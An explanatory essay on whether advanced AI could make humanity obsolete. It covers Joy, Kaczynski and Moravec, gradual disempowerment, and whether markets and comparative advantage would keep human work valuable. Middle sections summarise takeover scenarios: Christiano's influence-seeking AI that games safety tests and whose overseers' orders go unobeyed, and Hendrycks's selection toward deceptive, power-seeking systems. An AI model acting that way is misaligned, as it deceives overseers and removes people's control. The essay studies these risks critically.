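# Could advanced AI make humanity obsolete, and would markets and society restore the balance?

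## What would it mean for AI to make humanity obsolete?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence is the condition of people when the systems they live in no longer need their work, consent or attention. It does not require machines to rebel, as they do in the better-known story. Firms, governments and publishers find that a machine does the job more cheaply, and people lose the influence over the economy, the state and culture that they had because they were needed. The usual reply is that technology never develops in isolation, and that shifting prices, objections from voters and unions, and new institutions restore some balance. Both positions are older than today's AI systems, and both rely on terms ("obsolete", "balance") that have several meanings.

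### Joy's essay of 2000

In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published a well-known early statement of the worry, *Why the future doesn't need us*, by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was not opposed to technology, but he particularly feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could do what only states had done before.

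Joy thought self-replication made the danger new, because a bomb explodes only once but "one bot can become many". His most vivid example, taken from the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, is an artificial bacterium that outcompetes real bacteria, spreads like pollen and reduces the living world to dust within days. Joy concluded that people should give up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) replied that he had overlooked the social forces that slow and redirect technologies.

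Despite its title, very little of the essay is about people not being needed. Drexler's bacterium, for example, would kill people even if their work was still in full demand. The obsolescence argument appears mainly in two long quotations.

Joy found the first in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which reveals only on the next page that the passage's author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but admits that he "saw some merit in the reasoning".

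Kaczynski postulates that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, and he considers two scenarios. In the first, people let the machines decide. They accept more and more of the machines' decisions because the results are better, and society grows more complicated until no human being can make the decisions that keep the system running. Nobody turns the machines off, because that would amount to suicide. In the second, people keep control, but only a tiny elite holds it. The elite needs nobody's labour, and everyone else depends on its character. A ruthless elite may kill them. A humane one may coax the birth rate down until they die out, or it may keep them fed, occupied and psychologically adjusted, with "the status of domestic animals".

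The half about drift is more interesting because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people also lose the ability to understand and redirect the machines' decisions. Dependence alone isn't enough. People in rich countries already depend on power stations so heavily that switching them all off would be a catastrophe, yet nobody thinks this gives power stations control over them. Someone who expects human beings to keep the ability to understand and redirect the decisions, perhaps with the help of other machines, can accept the claim about dependence and still reject his conclusion.

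Joy's other long quotation comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who describes how rising prices could drive people extinct. When the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, Moravec writes, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years, helped by slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems. He argues that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing their prices beyond human reach and squeezing people "out of existence" without any hostility towards them.

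Moravec qualifies this by noting that real markets are not completely free. Governments could use taxes to support the human population "in high style" on what the robots produce, perhaps for a long while. In February 1999 The Futurist's *Robots* summed up Moravec's outlook as a long and idyllic retirement for humanity, possibly from 2050. But that support might not last, and Joy reports that Moravec expects robots to succeed us in the end. The qualification also leaves out ownership. Rising land prices hurt people who have to buy land but enrich those who already own it, so competition from robots would hurt only people who own little of what the robots want.

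### Four claims inside one word

Kaczynski combines at least four claims when he writes that "because human work will no longer be necessary the masses will be superfluous", moving from labour to everything else in one sentence.

1. Firms no longer need people as workers.
2. States no longer need people as taxpayers, soldiers or officials.
3. Culture no longer needs people as its makers.
4. People can no longer obtain what they need to stay alive.

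Even if machines did all the work in an economy, its government might still rely on people to fight, run its offices and accept its rule. For the state to become indifferent to people, machines would also have to supply its revenue and its force, and even that may not be enough. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes a world where robot companies supply the revenue and much of the force, yet the state still serves people because only people can vote. He begins with a breakdown in which people earn their living by amusing one another, their money drains into the automated industries and never comes back, and robots fill warehouses with goods that no one can buy. He then calls this scenario incomplete, because shareholders go on collecting dividends, and voters can tax the robot companies and pay out the proceeds as pensions, with a retirement age that creeps "towards birth". His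 real-world examples are the Gulf oil states, where hired foreign workers play the part of the robots and citizens enjoy free health care and undemanding jobs, though these examples illustrate citizens' comfort rather than their political influence.

If a government gets its income from automated industry and its force from automated weapons, and no longer answers to voters, it has lost its main reasons to please its citizens. That alone doesn't give it a reason to starve them. To conclude that it would, one needs the further premise that rulers in the long run look after only the people they need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this premise. Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite, which looks after people it doesn't need, is a counterexample, though not a very encouraging one.

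In culture, being outperformed is even less closely tied to becoming obsolete. Machines could produce better songs and novels than people do, and audiences might still want songs by people. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but human players still draw crowds. So better machine work doesn't make human artists unwanted unless audiences care only about the product. Even if audiences stopped caring who made the work, novelists without readers could still have enough to live on.

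Moravec's squeeze, in which people starve amid robot wealth, requires three conditions at once: machines bid up the price of food, land and energy, people own too little of those things to gain from the rise, and no government taxes the winners to support them. Extinction also doesn't require that people first become unnecessary, since Drexler's bacterium would kill everyone even if every employer, army and theatre still needed them. Evidence that firms are replacing clerks supports the first claim on the list, but it doesn't support the last without further argument.

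Kaczynski's postulate is at most partly true in 2026, since no machine does everything better than people. Joy, going by the growth of computing power, thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030. AI systems can already hold conversations and write working software. Earlier office machines such as calculators did the sums but left a person to judge which sums were worth doing, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems increasingly do both the work and the judging. Physical work is harder to hand over. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička (2026) counts physical and energy limits on AI built into machines among the hard constraints that will almost certainly apply to future systems too. For now, the claim about workers is most plausible for jobs that consist of handling words, numbers and code.

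### Feedback and balance

If machines displace people in one of these roles, the outcome depends on how everything else responds. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating once a room gets warm. Markets do this when a high price attracts new suppliers, who bring the price back down. Positive feedback amplifies a change, whether the change is good or bad. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, and the cycle repeats until the hall fills with a howl. The same kind of feedback occurs when profit buys political influence, which then protects more profit.

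Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual human decline include only feedback that amplifies the decline and none that slows it. This seems too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do recognise mechanisms that favour people, but argue that those mechanisms will break down as AI takes over human roles. The disagreement is about whether the mechanisms still work once nobody needs the people who operate them. For example, a strike can counteract a wage cut only if the employer needs the strikers' labour.

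People who expect society to adjust often say that equilibrium will be restored. An equilibrium is a state in which no force within the system pushes it to change. Anyone who predicts a return to equilibrium should be able to say whether such a state exists, whether it is stable, how long the return would take, and whether it would be good for the people living in it.

There may be no new balance that includes people. If a human employee costs a firm more in supervision and mistakes than their work brings in, the firm won't hire them at any wage above zero. In Moravec's example, the Americas did reach a new balance after the Isthmus of Panama rose, but with almost no marsupials left.

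Stability and speed are easier to see with a little arithmetic. Let $g_t$ be the gap in year $t$ between where things stand and where they would balance, and suppose each year multiplies the gap by a fixed number $r$:

$$g_{t+1} = r\,g_t$$

If $r$ is 0.9, a tenth of the gap closes each year, and half of it closes in six to seven years. If $r$ is 0.99, the same balance exists and is just as stable, but closing half the gap takes about 69 years, which is longer than a working life. If $r$ is 1.1, positive feedback dominates and the gap doubles roughly every seven years. If $r$ is −1.2, every response pushes in the right direction but overshoots so far that the swings get wider. Negative feedback is therefore not enough for stability, because a correction can be too strong or come too late. Real societies don't run on one fixed number, but these cases show that the existence of forces pushing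 back doesn't settle whether balance will return or whether anyone now alive will see it.

A labor market can be in balance at a wage too low to live on. If a machine does an hour of clerical work for 50 cents, no employer will pay a person more than that for the same hour. If the clerks have no better offer and accept, the market is in balance, because every employer who wants a clerk at that wage has one and every clerk willing to work at that wage has a job. But eight hours' pay is four dollars, which in a rich country will not cover a day's food and rent. Whether wages would fall that far depends on what else clerks could do and on how many machines there are.

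Thomas Malthus, an economist writing around 1800, described a balance of this sort, in which population grows until it presses against the food supply and hardship keeps it from growing further. His forecast was poor. Brown and Duguid point out that his figures implied a population 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew only about sixfold, and food production kept pace. His logic is sound enough, though, and it shows how a system can correct itself through the misery of the people in it. The computer designer Danny Hillis gave Joy a milder version of the same thought, telling him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Perhaps they would, but people could also get used to the condition Kaczynski described, in which they are reduced to the status of domestic animals.

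### Predictions that change what they predict

People also respond to what they expect to happen. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) remarks in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that predicting a bank's failure can cause it to fail, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. In his invented example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and the rumour comes true. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that provokes new behaviour, which makes the account true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of those involved must misread the sequence and believe that the bank was unsound all along. He also describes the run as positive feedback, since each withdrawal makes the next one more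 likely.

Merton thought such circles could be broken. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, the average was 28. He credits the new institutions, which removed the reason to panic. They probably deserve much of the credit, though other banking laws took effect in the same period and many of the weakest banks had already failed.

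A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts by changing people's behaviour. Merton calls it the "suicidal prophecy" and sets it aside in a footnote. Biggs calls it the mirror image of the self-fulfilling prophecy but leaves it out for lack of space. Brown and Duguid hope that Joy will prove to be a "self-unfulfilling" prophet, because his alarm may move society to prevent the disaster.

A warning about AI could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. Merton mentions two nations that each believe war is inevitable, arm themselves against the other, and so help to bring it about. Governments that fear a rival's AI could similarly rush to develop their own, while a government that fears the technology itself might slow it down. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning worked or was a false alarm, because no disaster happens in either case. To identify a self-fulfilling prophecy,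 Biggs asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and self-defeating warnings need the same test.

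## How could people lose control of society without any AI revolt?

In Kaczynski's drift scenario, people lose control because society grows too complicated for them to run. Kulveit and colleagues gave a different reason in January 2025. They argue that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them, so people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. They call this gradual disempowerment. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the case in *Position*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Position papers defend a view and needn't report experiments.

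### The six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether a chatbot or a government, satisfies what people want. They don't claim that today's institutions are just. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce outcomes that people want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
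3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, particularly in several systems together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

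The conclusion also assumes two things missing from this list: that AI will become more competitive than people in nearly every role, and that anyone who would rather keep people in those roles will lose out to rivals who wouldn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this separately for the economy, culture and the state.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

The paper's example of implicit alignment is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas do their jobs, mostly for their own benefit. The economy looks helpful because the customer has money, which comes mainly from the customer's own paid work.

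In the United States, people do most of the buying, and their work earns most of the income. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. These shares add up to more than 100% because the first divides GDP by who spends it and the second by who earns it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the 60% share as stable for over a century, but the Penn World Table, the data set they cite, starts in 1950.

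People can steer the economy explicitly through boycotts, strikes, donations and their choice of employer. Kulveit and his co-authors think implicit steering matters more, because most steering comes from ordinary purchases and work that nobody intends as steering. The two kinds overlap, since a strike is deliberate but still depends on the employer's need for labour. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so if machines took over human work, explicit controls such as strikes would fail much sooner than voting.

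### The economy

Firms have several reasons to hand work over to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. An accountant takes years to train, while a firm can run as many copies of an AI system as it has computers for. Firms that employ people also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions and follow safety rules, and AI systems bring few equivalent costs.

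Another pressure can start before any machine can do the job. Suppose students expect AI to take over translation. Fewer of them train as translators, and firms spend their training budgets on software instead. A few years later good translators are scarce, and the software looks necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. As in Merton's bank run, the expectation helps bring about the result, although here it may have been reasonable from the start. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, expects investors to reason the same way. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined investors in capital markets asking why they should pay to educate people when machines offer a better return.

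As AI took over people's work, it would also take over their decisions. Software already makes some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation, and AI could come to decide whom a firm hires and where it invests. Much of the existing debate is about whether AI will concentrate power among a few people. Kulveit and his co-authors add that much of that power could end up outside human control entirely, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee.

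Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their living standards but lose their share of influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If output grows to 1,000 while the labour share falls to 6%, wages still come to 60, and dividends or government payments may leave people richer than before. But wages have gone from most of the economy's income to a small fraction of it. They suggest that, at the extreme, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

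In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms. In the made-up economy, this happens if the 60 units no longer buy what they used to. Moravec's squeeze on land and energy could cause that. Suppliers might also stop making goods for human customers as their share of sales shrinks. Other things could become very cheap, so that people have endless entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that keep them content while being unable to get some necessities.

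### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary biology to explain culture, treating ideas, habits and values as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them, which has limited the damage, because an idea that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. The example fits only loosely, because ordinary believers could marry and it took a crusade and an inquisition to destroy the sect.

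AI could remove that limit. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea can spread because machines handle it easily, regardless of its effect on people. The nearest thing to a real case is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for machine-driven culture, because the harm was small, as Kulveit and his colleagues acknowledge, and Sydney still depended on people to spread it, which they did in large part because they found it fascinating.

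People would have understandable reasons to let this happen. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else. Once friends, news and entertainment all run through AI systems, avoiding those systems becomes lonely. Societies are also slow to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they were with spam and still are with social media, and faster cultural change would give them less time to learn.

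Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the relative outcome with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture might likewise flourish as a small part of a much larger machine culture. The comparison gives a good idea of the outcome but not of how it would come about, since Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest, disease and the seizure of their land. In the absolute outcome, people can't understand most of the culture around them, or they become a resource that networks of AI systems use in ideological fights. An ideology hostile to human beings could then survive even if it ruined its human followers.

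### The state

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think that needing taxpayers, soldiers, officials and willing obedience did much to push governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights.

AI could meet each of these needs. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble one of Moravec's oil states. A government that relies on human soldiers can't treat the population they come from too badly, and the soldiers can refuse orders. Automated police and armies would remove both restraints. With enough AI surveillance, a government might also stop protests before they form. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to follow it without asking another AI system.

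Governments would have their own reasons to replace people with AI. A country that kept people in charge of its defence and economic planning might fall behind one that didn't. Rulers may also like AI officials that don't take bribes, build a following of their own or object on grounds of conscience.

Duvenaud thinks unemployment itself could provoke repression. If 30% or 40% of people have no job and live on government payments, they have the time and motive to campaign for more, and he doubts a state could survive if it let them all protest as effectively as people can today. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, saw a tension in describing the same people as losing their power and as better than ever at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed that the government would crack down because they were effective. Governments have also met effective protest with concessions, but he thinks concessions would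 put a state at too great a disadvantage in competition with other countries.

Relative disempowerment by the state might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and voters would have little effect on the answers. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would work mainly to preserve itself, treating citizens as a security risk and removing human decisions from its procedures as a source of error. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the economy, culture and the state to restrain one another, because whoever gains power in one can use it to influence the others.

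### Obedient machines and selfish ones

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described part of this process, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). By trial and error, a campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and Christiano expects those goals to crowd out the others. In his scenario, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and advisers tell investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. For a while people notice the bad measures and fix them, but eventually this becomes so complicated that they leave it to trial and error too.

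This is the fourth of the six claims worked out in detail, and it doesn't require AI systems to disobey. For example, a system told to reduce complaints does reduce them.

The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would score well in training because that is how it gains influence, and a test for good behaviour would reward it for looking well-behaved. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce one. The result might be a cascade of failures during a war or a natural disaster, or it might be bloodless, with generals giving an order one day and finding that nobody carries it out. Either outcome is more or less a machine revolt, so this half of the essay supports a different worry from that of Kulveit and his co-authors.

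In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition could lead companies to give AIs more control and also favor the less scrupulous systems. He imagines a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking its work, gives it vaguer goals, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Some firms tell their systems never to break the law, while less careful firms tell theirs not to get caught. A system with the looser instruction has more options, so it tends to do better, and other firms copy it. Software could go through many generations in minutes, while a human generation takes decades. Hendrycks expects the surviving systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and "selfish", by which he means that they spread at people's expense, regardless of what, if anything, they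 feel.

Selection has this effect only if looser behaviour gets a system copied more, which depends on who decides what gets copied. Dogs are mostly friendlier than wolves because people spent thousands of years choosing which dogs had puppies. Customers, courts and regulators could similarly favour honest AI systems if they could tell which systems are honest and which only seem so. Hendrycks doubts that they could keep this up as AI improves and rivals cut corners, so his conclusion depends on oversight failing. Kulveit and colleagues intend their conclusion to hold even if every system obeys, which makes it harder to answer with better engineering. But they then can't use hostile machines to explain why people would fail to recover.

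### Observations and forecasts

Some of the premises are already true. Economies and governments harm many people through war and pollution, though the 80,000 Hours profile points out that humanity has become far more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. Economic power spills over into politics and culture, as the tobacco industry showed for decades. Markets sometimes reward things that even the buyers regret. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which its makers know is poor and viewers wish they had spent less time on. Giving each maker an obedient AI system wouldn't help, because any maker who switched to long educational videos would still lose viewers.

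Implicit alignment is harder to check. It is the causal claim that institutions treat people well because they need them, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that its importance is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. Retired people are a partial test. Few employers need them, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. This doesn't refute the claim, because retired people vote and have working children who also vote. But it suggests that a group can do well for a long time without being needed as workers if it keeps its other kinds of influence.

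The rest is forecast, since nobody has observed AI outcompeting people in almost every role, or institutions then drifting away from human interests. The forecasts describe plausible mechanisms but include almost no measurements. Kulveit and his co-authors propose some measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan and others were trying to build a disempowerment index. He also called the central claims vague and very hard to measure, since a researcher would first have to define what it means for a whole group to want something.

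### Duvenaud's probability of doom

In the same conversation, Wiblin asked Duvenaud how likely he thought a bad outcome was, and he answered "something like 70% to 80%" by 2100. He defines doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are not literally dead. They might, for example, have been forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

The estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future begins with people gradually losing some influence and then turns into a faster takeover, either by machines that people failed to align or by some other group.

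Duvenaud's estimate also depends heavily on what he counts as good. He is pessimistic mainly because unrestrained competition replaces every kind of creature with something more competitive, and he expects the same to happen to people. Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he thought a future full of competing intelligent beings was a good one. Duvenaud said it would be only 5% or 10%, mostly from the chance that a single stable power takes over and gets its values wrong. At least 60 percentage points of his estimate therefore come from a judgement about whether the winners of that competition would be worth having, rather than from a prediction about what will happen.

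### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could plausibly die out if they permanently lose the power to claim the substantial share of the world's resources they need to flourish.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that life would probably get better for most people at first, as goods and services became cheap. People might sit in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. In his account, the frightening phase comes once that economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, runs short. A family on an acre of land might then look "criminally decadent" if the same acre could power millions of virtual beings whom the rest of society finds more deserving.

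The change could come quickly, even after a long period of little change. Suppose machines occupy a thousandth of the usable land and their share doubles every five years. After 45 years they would hold about half of it, and five years later they would need all of it. This is only an illustration, since growth might not stay so steady or need so much land.

Wiblin objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system, so machines could leave people a generous part of it while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud asked who would make such a promise. He compared people to a monkey living in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest, but without one, the neighbour at the forest's edge always has something to gain by clearing a little more. He thinks the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also frightens him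 because a mistake there could last forever. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income indefinitely.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki argued that any claim of extinction needs its own argument. They break each path to disaster into steps and require separate evidence for each one. People are spread across the planet and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a disaster that wrecks global institutions may still leave survivors. This weakens the case for extinction by economic means, because high prices can starve people who buy their food, but a farming family that grows its own would first have to lose its land or its harvest.

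Something else would have to harm that family, such as eviction, war or a poisoned environment. Kulveit and his co-authors quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and thought the last survivors would most likely die in the 2040s. He named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes, and these could kill even people who never buy anything. The quoted passage doesn't show how he arrived at 50%.

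Kulveit and his co-authors would consider it an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost its say, even if people survived and lived comfortably. Whether it would be one is partly a question of values. The 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges that some versions of this outcome might resemble a utopia, with people living happily in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them.

### Would the loss be permanent?

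Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they must also permanently lose every realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions to machines isn't enough, and neither is depending on them. To keep the conditions apart, the two authors use separate quantities. One is $H_{\text{agency}}$, the influence people have at a given moment, on a rough scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given some AI-driven process $F$:

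$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(\text{no permanent loss of agency} \mid F)$$

Under a foreign occupation that is about to collapse, $H_{\text{agency}}$ may be close to 0 while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is high. In a pleasant society that still holds meaningful elections but is dismantling every means of reversing course, $H_{\text{agency}}$ could be high while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is close to 0. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the notation can't be used to estimate how likely the outcome is. It does help show why it is a mistake, though a common one, to call a loss of influence permanent just because it is severe or very long. A claim of permanence also needs an explanation of why people couldn't regain their influence.

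Kulveit and colleagues partly explain why people might not be able to regain power. People have often won power back by withholding something their rulers needed, as strikers, mutineers and tax rebels do. If machines supply the labour, the force and the revenue, these methods stop working at about the same time as people lose their everyday influence. Earlier regimes, however cruel, also tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, but an automated state might survive that failure. Elections, courts and ownership don't depend directly on withholding labour, so their failure needs a separate argument.

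On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave another reason why handing the world's work to AI could be permanent. Once something like 100 billion AI workers were doing that work, he said, people would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Eventually nearly all of the "people" doing anything, by which he meant the machines, would be against undoing it. This is a strong reason to expect permanence if AI systems have wishes of their own. If they obey people, the remaining obstacle is that people couldn't manage without them.

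If the machines are obedient, the main obstacle to regaining control is competition. Christiano predicted in 2019 that states which slowed down would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about the remedies they suggest, such as taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. The more such rules cost, the more firms gain by evading them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. But they also write that people can still intervene, so the loss of control they describe would become permanent only later, after people had failed to act.

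Countries can end a competition by agreement, as they have sometimes done with weapons. Duvenaud says people still have a lot of influence now but coordinate badly across borders. He expects their influence to shrink while the world's ability to coordinate grows, partly because AI systems could help enforce agreements that no one can enforce today. People could keep their place in society if countries reach such agreements while people still have a say in them. Otherwise, machines may outcompete people first and later coordinate without them.

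## Would markets keep human work valuable?

Kulveit and his co-authors assume that people lose their economic role once AI does nearly every job better. But economists have long argued that someone can be worse at everything and still earn a living. Whoever gives up the least of other goods to make something has a comparative advantage in it, even if another producer is better at making everything. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that needs less labour to make every good.

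Suppose a person can write one report or cook one meal in an hour, while an AI system can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals. The AI is faster at both. But it gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks, while a person gives up only one. People therefore have a comparative advantage in cooking.

Whether a cook can live on this depends on the price of an AI hour. If AI hours are scarce and a report sells for $1, an AI hour is worth $100 because it produces 100 reports. A meal takes the AI a tenth of an hour, so an AI-made meal costs $10, and a cook who makes one meal an hour can earn up to $10. If anyone can instead rent as many AI hours as they like for $2 each, an AI-made meal costs 20 cents, and no customer will pay the cook more than that for an hour's work. Trade continues, and the cook still earns more by cooking than by writing reports, which now sell for 2 cents each, but no one can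 live on 20 cents an hour.

If AI lowers the full price of a meal as much as it lowers a cook's hourly pay, an hour's pay still buys the same number of meals. If meals took only labour, AI could not make the cook go hungry, because people could always cook for themselves. But meals also take ingredients, fuel and a kitchen, and the prices of these may not fall when the price of cooking does. Much of the disagreement among economists is about whether AI labour will stay scarce and whether these other things will stay affordable.

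### Scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks an hour of AI work may well stay expensive. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he says it is possible, perhaps even likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024, even if AI becomes better than people at every conceivable task.

His reason is that anyone who uses computing power for one job gives up using it for another. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the AI's computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment loses $1,000. It makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor, although the AI would produce five times as much value there. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else hires a secretary for the same reason. Econlib's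 *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar case, in which time limits what people can do and computing power limits what AI can do.

Many readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for any of this to matter. He answered that no amount of abundance removes the opportunity cost, because people spend the new wealth AI creates and so drive up the price of its most productive uses. He's right that something can become plentiful and stay expensive, but his answer requires the best uses of AI to keep their value as AI hours multiply. If AI systems write so many reports that buyers will pay only 2 cents for another one, an AI hour is worth $2 again and the cook is back to 20 cents. Investors will also keep building data centres for as long as an AI hour earns more than it costs to supply, which pushes its price down towards that cost. Something therefore has to limit construction,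 and Smith points to chip factories, whose cost has doubled about every four years.

An estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection from a research organisation that tracks AI, gives some idea of how scarce AI hours are. It is that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI improved at that rate only at cooking, a $10 AI-made meal would cost 77 cents after a year and 6 cents after two. If it improved just as fast at writing reports, and reports still sold for $1, making a meal would still mean giving up ten reports, worth $10. Cheaper AI hurts the cook when it improves faster at cooking than at its most valuable use, or when the output of that use falls in price.

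Another estimate is that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with more than three billion workers in the world. So AI hours on the best systems look scarce for at least the next year or two. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

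When Smith republished his essay two years later, he complained that most people had mistaken a possibility for a guarantee. He wrote that comparative advantage will protect people if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. Scarce computing power is one such limit, and legal restrictions on data centres' use of energy and land are another. He now favours such laws, so his case for the market relies partly on governments.

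### New tasks for people

The doctor's example assumes a fixed list of jobs, but the list has grown throughout modern history. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist in 1950. In the strongest model of market self-correction, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), research can either automate tasks that people do or create new ones in which people have the advantage. Automation lowers the cost of producing things with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and new human tasks more profitable, so firms have a reason to keep adding to the list.

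In a made-up example, a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and software can do the same work for $20, so automating it saves $10 an hour. As firms automate, displaced bookkeepers look for other work and wages fall to $25. Automation now saves only $5, so fewer developers pursue it. A new service that takes an hour of human work and sells for $28 would have lost money at the old wage but now makes a profit. Research shifts towards finding uses for human work, and wages recover. The same process can work without wages falling, as long as they rise more slowly than productivity.

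This is negative feedback, and Acemoglu and Restrepo give the condition under which it produces a stable balance. The outcome depends on the long-run cost of renting capital (machines, software, buildings) relative to the wage. If capital is cheap enough, firms eventually automate every task. Otherwise, the economy settles on a stable path where automation and the creation of new tasks advance together.

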